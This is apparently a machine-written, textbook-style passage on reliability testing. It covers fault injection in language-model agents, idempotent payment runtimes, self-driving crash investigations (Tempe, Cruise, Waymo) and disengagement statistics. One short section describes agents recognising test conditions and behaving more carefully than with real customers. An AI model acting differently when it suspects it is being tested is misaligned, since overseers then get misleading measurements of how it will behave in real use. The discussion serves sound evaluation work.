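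The committee also warns against relying too much on detectors. A car can refuse to drive in fog only if it recognises fog, and a detector that uses machine learning will make mistakes. Networks also learn only the features they need for their training task, so a new kind of object may look familiar if it differs only in features the network never learned. Developers can test a detector on examples kept out of training, but the National Academies report finds that nobody can check before deployment whether those examples represent what the system will meet.

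The committee therefore recommends that systems act cautiously while they are uncertain. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches, which gives the network more frames and shortens the stopping distance. The committee also wants developers to collect new situations that arise in operation, retrain the network and adapt the rest of the system to handle them.

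## Fault injection in language-model agents run by explicit workflows

The refund program uses its language model only to label messages. In many newer systems the model also proposes actions, such as looking up an order or paying a customer, and a state machine rejects any action that isn't allowed in the current state. Developers call these systems agents. The programs through which the model acts, such as a database search or a payment service, are its tools.

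A brief error can do more lasting harm in a language-model agent than in a self-driving car. Driving software replaces a wrong throttle command within a sixtieth of a second, but a refund agent can't overwrite a payment it has already made. Faults that occur around the time a tool changes something outside the system therefore deserve the most attention.

### Legal moves and safe returns

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, define such an agent by five things:

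(*S*, *A*, δ, *M*, *H*)

*S* is the finite set of states, *A* the set of actions, *M* the agent's memory and *H* the history of its steps. δ lists the legal moves as triples of a state, an action and the next state. In a refund agent, δ would include (CHECK, pay the refund, PAY) but not (READ, pay the refund, PAY), so the state machine would block a payment that the model proposed before looking up the order. δ restricts the sequence of actions but not their content, so refunding the wrong order from CHECK is legal unless a guard prevents it.

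DART is a program that decides how far an agent should go back after a failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, then picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data then turn out to be out of date. The state machine allows the assistant to go back and redo the proposals, but the invitations have already gone out for a time that may not be on the new list.

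DART lets an agent return to a saved point only if it can identify which piece of work failed, the repetition stays within that piece, and the rules for outside effects allow it. It also blocks the return if finished work depends on the piece that failed. To check this, it uses lists of what each piece of work reads and writes. If *W*(*p*) is everything that piece *p* wrote and *R*(*q*) is everything that a finished piece *q* read, the agent may not redo *p* alone when the two lists overlap:

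*W*(*p*) ∩ *R*(*q*) ≠ ∅

The lists tend to be longer than necessary, so DART may block some harmless returns. People have to decide on the lists and the possible saved points in advance. This took a reviewer 27 minutes in one timed session for the scheduling task.

Yang and colleagues injected failures into agents for three tasks. The table covers 21 cases, each run five times, in which the choice of saved point mattered. It gives the median number of repeated actions and the median time from the failure to the next milestone.

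| Task | Repeat the whole task | Return to the start of the failed piece | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 actions, 25.8 s | Failed | 1 action, 2.5 s |
| Scheduling | 29 actions, 34.7 s | Failed | 1 action, 1.1 s |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 actions, 21.2 s | Failed | 2 actions, 2.1 s |

In one scheduling case, the agent submitted the schedule and then failed while displaying it. The agent couldn't safely return to the start of that piece of work, because the start came before the submission. DART returned it to a later point and repeated one action.

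These cases were chosen because simple recovery has trouble with them. In 12 more ordinary cases, returning to the start of the failed piece worked as well as DART. With one GPT model, DART succeeded in only 80% of runs on a navigation case.

Yang and colleagues also audited 47 recovery decisions across five tasks. DART allowed 35 returns, none of them harmful, and correctly blocked the other 12. By the zero-failure rule, 35 harmless returns would only show that fewer than about 8% are harmful, even if the cases were a random sample. The researchers themselves wrote the rules that defined "harmful".

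DART responds only to failures that produce a signal, such as an error message or a timeout. When it blocks a return, the agent repeats the whole task. Yang and colleagues describe this as always safe, but a refund agent that repeats the whole task after PAY may pay the customer twice.

### A crash after the payment

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how to prevent this. The experiment used a runtime, which is the program that carries out the model's proposals, and a small test database as the target of its actions. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the state of a case. A refund of £40 would pass through the full version of the runtime like this:

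1. The runtime checks that the agent has permission to pay.
2. It reserves the action by writing it to a ledger on disk with an identifier, then marks it as in flight.
3. It dispatches the request to the payment service, with a key calculated from the identifier and the content of the request.
4. The payment service pays the customer and stores the key.
5. The runtime saves evidence of the result.
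6. It marks the refund as completed in the ledger.

Suppose the runtime crashes just after the payment service has paid a refund. The customer has the money, but the ledger still lists the refund as in flight. The ledger would look the same if the runtime had crashed just before sending the request, when no money had moved. If the runtime resends the request, it may pay the customer twice, but if it treats the refund as paid, the customer may never get the money.

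Two mechanisms deal with different parts of this problem. Idempotency means repeating a request has no further effect. Here, the payment service doesn't pay again if the request carries a key it has already stored. Reconciliation means the restarted runtime queries the payment service to find out whether the action was carried out. If it was, the runtime can complete the ledger entry. If there is no clear answer, the entry stays unresolved.

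Xu's oracle is a separate record at the target that lists every operation the target carried out. A tester can't judge the result from the ledger because the crash leaves it incomplete. If the record lists two operations for one action, the action was repeated, and if it lists one operation that has no completed entry in the ledger, the runtime lost track of that operation.

### Preventing repetition and finding out what happened

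Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes at different steps, lost responses and failed disk writes. The experiment compared the full runtime with three simpler designs and with versions that each lacked some of its parts. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux, of which 4,000 on each platform contained no fault. In the main comparisons, each trial of one design was paired with a trial of another on the same proposal and fault. The two platforms produced the same counts:

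| Outcome | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an action without valid permission | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 in the simplest design |
| Repeated an action after a crash or a replayed request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler design |
| Left the outcome ambiguous after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Recovered correctly | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger's reservation and completion records |

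The version without reconciliation never repeated an action either, but it left all 100 outcomes ambiguous, because a key that stops a second payment doesn't show whether the first one happened. A shop using this version would avoid double refunds, but a clerk would have to look up every interrupted refund.

A follow-up experiment, in which the target's response was lost or delayed, shows one reason the simpler designs didn't repeat every action. They repeated every alert and every ticket update but no change to a case's state, because the target accepted such a change only from a particular earlier state and the first attempt had already moved the case out of that state. This check had the same effect as an idempotency key. The count of repeated actions can also overstate the harm, since updating a ticket twice may leave the same text in it, whereas paying a refund twice would cost the shop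 money both times.

Xu ran this follow-up because 500 of the original trials on each platform lacked proof that the fault had occurred. Xu classed those trials as unknown rather than as passes, and added receipts to the new trials to confirm each fault. The full runtime repeated none of 100 actions, while each simpler design repeated 66.

The protection cut throughput to about one-seventh on both Linux and Windows. It fell from 319 actions a second in the simplest design to 42 in the full runtime on Linux, and from 20.6 to 3.0 on Windows. Checking permission alone didn't measurably slow the system, and it prevented every unauthorised action. Xu didn't time the other parts separately, and the Windows computer wrote its data to an external USB drive, so the slowdown might be smaller with a better set-up.

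The full runtime also does not complete an action without evidence. When Xu made evidence writes fail, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unfinished. In 25 of the paired trials, the simplest design finished correctly and the full runtime did not, even though the target had carried out the action exactly once. Designers can choose whether an agent should stop in this situation, as a bank might prefer, or carry on, as a shop sending delivery notices might.

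These counts are less informative than the number of trials suggests. For 0 of 200, the zero-failure rule would put the rate of repeated actions below 1.5%, but the rule assumes independent trials, and these all reuse 24 constructed cases and 96 model responses, which contain just 42 different proposals. In the follow-up, the full runtime did better than the simplest design in 8 of 12 cases and tied in the other four. The agreement between Windows and Linux shows that one program behaves consistently on two machines, and Xu does not claim it as independent replication. Xu's team also built the target and the oracle, and Xu has not published the data. The main finding is still plausible, because databases have long used similar logs and recovery procedures for the same reasons.

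Xu collected the model responses before the fault trials and replayed them in every design. The comparison is fair because each design had to handle the same proposals, but it tests only the system around the model. A live model that read "outcome unknown" might wait, ask a clerk or propose the refund again. If the runtime gave the new proposal a new identifier, the key would change and the payment service would pay a second time.

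### When the model reads the error message

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. An injection program made some tool calls fail, and the model had to decide how to respond. The study covers 1,280 runs.

| Injected fault | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 98.75% |
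| Incomplete responses | 97.5% |
| A mixture of faults | 96.25% |
| Refusals because of too many requests | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that refusals do the most harm, but the differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. Each row covers 80 runs, with five failures for refusals, three for the mixture and one for timeouts.

Rewording the instructions had a clearer effect. When Gupta added irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160).

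The good result for timeouts does not apply to the crash that Xu studied. Gupta's injection program returns a timeout message without running the tool, so the agent can safely try again. A real payment service may make a payment and then time out. To test this, the injection program would have to run the tool, discard its response and then report a timeout.

The oracle would also have to detect unwanted extra actions. Gupta's check for flight bookings verifies that the right flight is confirmed for the right passenger, so an agent that had also booked the passenger on another flight would pass.

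### Messages that arrive incomplete

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into the messages that language-model agents send one another. The paper contrasts this with AgentChaos, an earlier tool that alters the responses from the model's provider. Altering those responses tests how a workflow handles a bad answer from the model, much as overwriting the network's report tests how the braking controller handles a bad report. Changing the messages between agents tests whether one agent will notice that another's work is missing.

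Zhou and colleagues ran three workflows on 100 tasks with three models. In the basic workflow, a planner gives a worker its instructions, the worker uses tools to gather evidence, a verifier checks the evidence, and a decision agent produces the answer. The researchers removed, cut short, altered or delayed messages, or replaced them with old ones. Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect, 80.2% failed. Some of these tasks would have failed without a fault, and the researchers chose how often each fault occurred, so 80.2% isn't the failure rate for ordinary use.

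The more useful result concerns silent failures, in which the workflow carries on without any immediate sign of trouble and later fails. The researchers had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, and 20.7% of these were silent. The share depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
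| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Instructions to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A lost message usually stops the workflow because the next agent has nothing to work on, but an incomplete message still passes a guard that checks only whether a message has arrived. In one run, the verifier accepted the evidence it received even though three required pieces were missing. The final answer was correct, but the oracle counted the run as a failure because the answer lacked the required evidence. An oracle that checked only answers would have passed the run, so the silent-failure rate depends partly on what the task requires.

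Agents often recovered from a lost tool result if they could obtain another. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 runs on website-administration tasks in which a tool result was lost. In 82 runs, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. When the fault instead affected the handover of the finished evidence, the agents made no further tool calls and none of the runs succeeded.

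One workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% for the others. Its advantage came almost entirely from a second path, on which the worker also sent its evidence straight to the decision agent. The injected fault affected only the path through the verifier, so an undamaged copy always reached the decision agent. Zhou and colleagues report that recovery fails when the same fault affects every path, as a network outage might. The 53.0% result is therefore good evidence for sending important information by separate paths, but it doesn't show how often those paths would fail together.

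Switching to a different model turned only 0.2% to 4.5% of failures into successes, because even a better model can't use evidence that never reaches it. Switching to the workflow with the second path fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures.

### Combined faults in a fixed workflow

Written rules can also fail silently when every message is complete. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) compared three ways of handling broken tools in 19 scenarios. In a fixed workflow, developers had written a fallback for each likely single fault, such as sending a text message when email was down. In the ReAct design, a language model decided what to do at every step. Bholani's own router represents the tools as nodes in a graph with weighted connections and calculates the working route with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the router sets the weights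 of that tool's connections to infinity and recalculates. It calls the language model only when no route is left.

The fixed workflow handled 16 scenarios correctly and failed silently in three:

- Email and text messages were both down, so the customer got a refund but no notification.
- A payment provider, email and text messages were all down, and again the customer heard nothing.
- The main flight, hotel and confirmation services were all down. The workflow booked the trip through backup providers but never sent the confirmation.

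The router and ReAct both handled all 19 scenarios correctly, but the router needed 9 calls to the language model and ReAct needed 123. Bholani used mock tools and a mock language model with fixed responses, and also built the fixed workflow. The experiment therefore shows that this workflow lacked some rules, but not how often real workflows lack them or how a real model would have responded.

Bholani argues that developers can't write a rule for every combination of faults, because eight tools that can each be up or down give 256 combinations. Bholani thinks a final check that enumerated the combinations would have the same problem. This seems too pessimistic for these three failures, because a guard that lets the workflow finish only after a notification has gone out would catch all of them, whatever the cause. An automated test could also run all 256 combinations fairly quickly with mock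 tools.

Bholani claims that the router never skips a step silently, because it either finds another route or asks the language model for help. This holds for tools that are clearly down, the only kind of tool failure in the scenarios. The router would accept incomplete data from a tool, like the verifier in Zhou's experiment.

Rerouting can create the repeated payment that Xu's runtime prevents. Suppose the first payment provider pays the refund and then times out. The router treats that provider as broken and sends the refund through the second one. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the second provider has no record of the key. To avoid paying twice, the router would have to check the refund's status with the first provider before rerouting, and wait if it got no answer.

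### Evidence from 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 reports of failures outside the laboratory in systems with at least two AI components. Of these reports, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They classed 51% of the incidents as silent degradation, meaning the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

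In one case, a company's search system began using a new model to convert documents into numbers but kept using the old one for users' questions. The two sets of numbers weren't comparable, so the search returned irrelevant documents without reporting an error. A language model wrote fluent answers from those documents for nine days, until a user complained.

The percentages describe the collection rather than AI systems in general. Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an engineer. Failures that nobody has noticed are therefore missing.

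Their figures for protective measures warrant more caution. They tested only a six-component system they had built, not a live one, and injected one fault for each of the 23 failure types on their own list. They report, for example, that strict data types at every boundary eliminated 92% of integration failures. They also report that combining at least three measures cut recovery time by 71%, but the comparison system had only basic monitoring, without the automatic retries that many teams already use.

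One of Paul and Nandy's examples can't have happened as described. They write that a threshold of 0.85 changed in the seventeenth decimal place when one program passed it to another, so an equality test failed and the system dropped 23% of its results. Both programs would normally store the number in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two printed values differ by only 10⁻¹⁷, so they would be stored as the same number and the test would succeed. Some other conversion may have caused the incident. Paul and Nandy say that strict data types prevent this kind of failure, but a type check would accept either value as an ordinary number.

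### From tested components to whole tasks

Developers often test the model, the tools and the state machine separately. There are good reasons to doubt that the combined results of these tests support claims about an agent's trajectory, which is the whole sequence of its states and actions in one task.

Some requirements, such as "pay each refund once", apply only to the trajectory. If an agent pays the same refund twice, the payment service has worked correctly both times, so a test of a single payment would not detect the error. In Paul and Nandy's example, the components of the search system also each passed their checks.

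Steps also receive different inputs in tests than in use. The tester probably gives each step a clean input, while in use it receives whatever the earlier steps produced. Zhou's verifier might do very well on complete evidence and still accept a message with three items missing. Suppose a task has ten steps and each succeeds in 99% of its tests. If those rates held within real trajectories, at least 90% of tasks would succeed, however the failures were related, because the ten failure rates of 1% add up to 10%. Flawed inputs from earlier steps could make the real success rates lower.

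The number of possible trajectories also grows quickly with the number of steps. If each of the ten steps can succeed, fail visibly or return something incomplete, testing every outcome of each step separately takes 30 tests, but there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible trajectories.

A state machine can make most of these combinations equivalent, but this works less well for an agent than for the braking controller. The controller responds the same way however it reached TRACK, which is why five short runs could cover every sequence of inputs. An agent's language model usually receives the history of the task as well as the current state, so two trajectories that reach CHECK may lead it to different proposals if one contains a customer's angry message or a misleading error message.

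Developers can still prove that some claims hold for every trajectory, whatever the model proposes. If the state machine allows only one payment identifier per order, and the payment service never pays twice for the same identifier, the agent can't pay a refund twice through that service. The proof depends on both conditions, and Bholani's router would invalidate it by switching to a second provider.

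Such proofs are better at ruling out harmful actions than at showing that the agent is useful. To measure how often customers with a valid claim get their refund, the shop has to test complete tasks, or at least test each component on inputs recorded from complete tasks, including tasks in which something had already gone wrong. Each trial under the zero-failure rule would then be a complete task.

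### Agents that recognise a test

Even complete tasks may give misleading results if the agent can recognise that it is being tested. The signs could include a customer called Test User, an order number in the wrong format or a payment service that fails on every fifth call. If the model responds by, for example, checking its work more carefully than it would with real customers, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more of the same tests will not correct it.

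Testers can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test by replaying real messages and injecting faults no more often than they occur in use, although testing rare faults then takes many more runs. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with records of its real work. A guard written into the workflow to limit each order to one payment applies the same rule in tests and in real work.

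## What accidents and operating records show

Testers start with a fault and see whether it causes a failure, while accident investigators start with a failure and look for the fault that caused it, often with logs that cover every second. Once the failure is known, it is easy to design a test that would have exposed it, but harder to say how a tester could have thought of that test beforehand.

### Tempe, March 2018

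On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
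| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
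| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. But when the label changed, a written rule made the software ignore those positions. It then treated an unknown object as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The sensors located the woman repeatedly for more than five seconds, yet the software never identified her as walking across the road. Uber's software discarded her earlier positions after a single change of label, whereas the invented braking controller deletes a pedestrian from its record only after three missed frames.

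A second rule applied once the software detected an emergency, defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. The software then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

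The lost history probably mattered more than the much-discussed delay. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was 48 metres from the point of impact when 2.5 seconds remained, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits. It could therefore have stopped if it had predicted her path correctly at that moment. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. Braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, although even a slightly later arrival might have given her time to walk clear.

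Two other safeguards were missing. The operator was looking down until about a second before the impact, and her phone was streaming a television show. The car's original Volvo emergency braking was switched off, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

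A tester could have exposed the first rule by simulating an object that crosses the road at walking speed, keeping its measured positions correct but changing its label every half second. Devising this test would have required suspecting that the network might locate an object accurately for several seconds without classifying it consistently. A simpler test, with a person crossing away from a crosswalk, might also have exposed the rule. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for such pedestrians.

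The second rule would have been harder to catch because the software followed it exactly. A tester who forced a late emergency and compared the result with the written design would have recorded a pass. To catch the problem, the test would have needed an oracle based on what should happen to the pedestrian, and a simulated operator who did not react.

Uber changed both rules after the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the sensor data through its new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that these and Uber's other changes fixed this case, but it is little evidence about other cases, because the developers already knew which one the software had to pass.

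### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise crash began when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

| Seconds from impact | What the software registered | What the taxi did |
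|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | No risk from the collision in the next lane | Kept going at 28 km/h |
| −2.0 | Lost continuous track of the pedestrian | Kept going |
| −0.78 | No collision yet, though she was entering its lane 6.6 metres ahead | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | Something occupying the road ahead | Started to brake and steer |
| 0 | A side impact | Hit her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | A side impact | Came to a stop on top of her |
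| 1.83 | A side impact | Started to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip | Began slowing down |
| 8.8 | Wheel slip | Stopped for good |

The taxi dragged her about six metres while pulling over, which was its fallback mode. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports Exponent's finding that the taxi could have stayed where it was but pulled over because its software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. The software also did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

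The taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The braking controller's rule that one "no obstacle" report can release a stopped car has the same weakness, because it lets the car move based on a single judgement that may be wrong.

The wheel-slip check worked better. The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement and one wheel spun, so the software slowed the car without recognising that somebody was underneath. Without the check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Her legs were in the side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The check limited the harm after the perception software had failed because it used a crude signal that did not depend on recognising a person.

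Accounts differ on whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Carrier Management reports the finding that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman cites Exponent's own calculation that the taxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for brake delay. Both can be true, because the software did not need to predict that the other car would throw her there in order to react in time.

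A tester could have exposed the dangerous pull-over by placing a dummy under a simulated taxi, overwriting the collision type with each wrong value in turn, and requiring the taxi to stay put. The tests of entering and leaving fallback could have included this case, but only if whoever wrote them had thought of a person lying outside the laser sensors' view. Even afterwards, some Cruise staff found it hard to take seriously the events that led to this situation. Koopman quotes one description of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical".

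A more general test would have required less imagination. A tester could have listed every guard that lets the taxi move after a collision and asked what would happen if each guard's input were wrong. This might have led to the rule Koopman recommends, that a taxi which may have hit a pedestrian should not move again until remote staff approve it.

### San Francisco, December 2025

A fallback that waits for human approval can also fail when the approval comes late. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some answers were delayed.

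Such a delay can grow quickly. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If taxis send 30 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 taxis are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes for its answer.

Each taxi might pass a test at a junction where the signals are off, because remote staff can answer promptly when only one taxi is being tested. The power cut led to a common-cause failure of the confirmation step, because it made many taxis need the same few people at once. With hindsight, the right test would simulate the whole fleet, switch off all the signals in a district and limit the number of staff. Designing it would have required treating the remote staff as a component with limited capacity, and recognising that requests which are independent on an ordinary day would arrive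 together.

### Disengagements per mile

These cases show how failures happened, but a count of failures is useful only alongside the distance driven. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report how far the cars drove and each disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode.

Pan and colleagues, in their review of reliability methods for AI, reanalysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They used this model for each company:

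expected disengagements in month *t* = miles driven × exp(α + β*t*)

Here α sets the company's initial rate per mile and β describes how it changes. If β is −0.072, the rate falls by 7% each month, because exp(−0.072) ≈ 0.93. The 95% ranges in the table follow from the standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate | 95% range |
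|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its cars drove only about 98,000 miles.

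The ranges also allow for overdispersion, which means that the counts vary more than a simple model of chance predicts. If disengagements happened independently at a steady rate per mile, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A company averaging nine a month would then have a standard deviation of three. Real disengagements may cluster, for instance when a company sends its cars to a difficult new district or installs a faulty update. A run of good months is then weaker evidence of improvement than the Poisson model would suggest.

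For Waymo, the variance was 2.03 times what the Poisson model predicts. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error of β by √2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's estimated β of −0.021 had looked like a slight improvement of borderline statistical significance, but after the correction it was indistinguishable from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear, even though Pony AI's counts were the most scattered of the four.

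Waymo's cars may still have improved. Over the 23 months from the first month to the last, the corrected range for the change in the rate runs from a 70% fall to a rise of about a quarter. The correction widens the range but doesn't explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues name changes in the fleet and the mix of routes as possible causes, and warn that monthly totals hide differences between individual cars.

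### Why disengagements don't measure danger

A disengagement may follow a dangerous mistake, but it may also follow a fault in data recording or the end of the mapped area, and it need not involve a crash. Pan and colleagues point out that counting disengagements also leaves out dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over.

Uber's car in Tempe disengaged twice on its last drive. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and soon switched it back on. The second came when she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. In a simple count of disengagements, the two would look the same, and the five seconds in which the software misjudged the pedestrian's path would not appear.

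The disengagement rate also depends on the operators in the cars. A company could lower it by telling them to intervene later, without changing the software. For a taxi with no operator, like the one in the Cruise crash, the count is much less informative because nobody is on board to take over. Cruise's steady improvement in 2018 and 2019 was evidence about disengagements during testing, but it could not show how a later driverless taxi would behave after a collision.

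Crashes measure safety more directly, but severe ones are so rare that a clean record may mean little. Before the fatal crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route in Tempe about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Uber's records from all its test locations listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had the test car hit a person. At the average American death rate, human drivers would have had less than a 1% chance of killing anyone in 560,000 miles, so the record was no evidence that Uber's car was as safe as a human driver. Operators may also have prevented some crashes by taking over.

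The four companies in the California data also drove too few miles for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Together they drove about 4.3 million miles, in which average American drivers would cause about three reported injuries and 0.05 deaths. A comparison also needs human crashes from similar streets and times of day, counted by the same rules. Cars full of sensors record minor scrapes that human drivers never report, so comparing all recorded crashes could make the automated cars look worse than they are. National averages are also a poor basis for comparison because they include motorways and country roads where the automated cars may never go.

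### Real faults that testers cannot inject

Engineers can use records of past failures to decide which faults to inject. Yu and colleagues examined how well the two match in their survey of 160 papers and code repositories. They divided AI systems into layers, listed the kinds of failure that researchers had found in each, and checked whether any of the injection tools they reviewed could reproduce them. Their comparison gives these counts for the five layers above the hardware:

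| Layer | Kinds of real failure | Kinds no tool could inject | Examples of the missing kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that users reach | 9 | 2 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
| Neural network and its training | 10 | 0 | None |
| Software framework for building networks | 6 | 4 | Misused functions, poor performance |
| Toolkit for running them on graphics processors | 11 | 5 | Failed communication between processors |
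| Platform that shares out computing work | 11 | 6 | Wrong access rights, memory leaks, overload |

The tools had no counterpart for 17 of the 47 kinds of fault. They were good at changing numbers, such as training data, weights and activations, but poor at reproducing the mistakes people make in writing, configuring and maintaining the surrounding software. In three of the five layers, they had no counterpart for wrong configuration. The mismatched models in the search system that Paul and Nandy described were a fault of this kind.

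The survey counts kinds of failure, and a rare kind counts the same as a common one, so 17 of 47 doesn't mean that tools miss 36% of failures. A tick in the comparison shows only that some tool can produce a fault of that kind, and the injected fault may be much simpler than the real one. Many of the failures concern training and hosting neural networks. Newer tools may have filled some of the gaps since 2024.

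The comparison has hardly begun for language-model agents. Pan and colleagues found no public collection of agent failures that also records how much the agents were used and under what conditions.

The road cases suggest that better injection tools would solve only part of the problem. Overwriting a label or a collision type is easy, and tools that researchers have used on driving software can already do similar things. Testers lacked a reason to choose those values at those moments, and an oracle that would reject the result. Investigators reported no hardware or software failure in Tempe or in the Cruise crash. The rules were inadequate for the situation, so checking that the software followed them would not have revealed the problem.

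### What a single case can establish

A well-documented accident proves that a failure mechanism exists. If a developer claims that a fallback can never move a car while somebody is trapped underneath, one accident like Cruise's refutes the claim for that design. It also gives other developers a reason to look for the same mechanism in their own systems, even if their software is quite different.

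A single case cannot show how common a failure mechanism is. Pan and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The case shows that such an error can reach a customer, but it would look the same whether the chatbot made one mistake in a hundred answers or one in a million, because the record does not include the correct answers. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this if nobody counts the uses that went well. Severe accidents also attract investigators, while a car that loses track of a pedestrian and happens to miss her may leave no report.

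Case reports also depend on what companies disclose. Cruise's lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to the investigation report Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Cruise tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it clearly. Anyone classifying the accident from Cruise's spoken account would have recorded a collision caused by another driver and missed that the fallback had failed.

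Developers can avoid some of these problems in their own records. The shop with the refund program, for example, could log every message, the label the model gave it, each change of state and the software version, and have a clerk check a random sample. The shop could then estimate how often refunds are wrong, which it couldn't do from complaints alone because customers who receive too much money may not complain.
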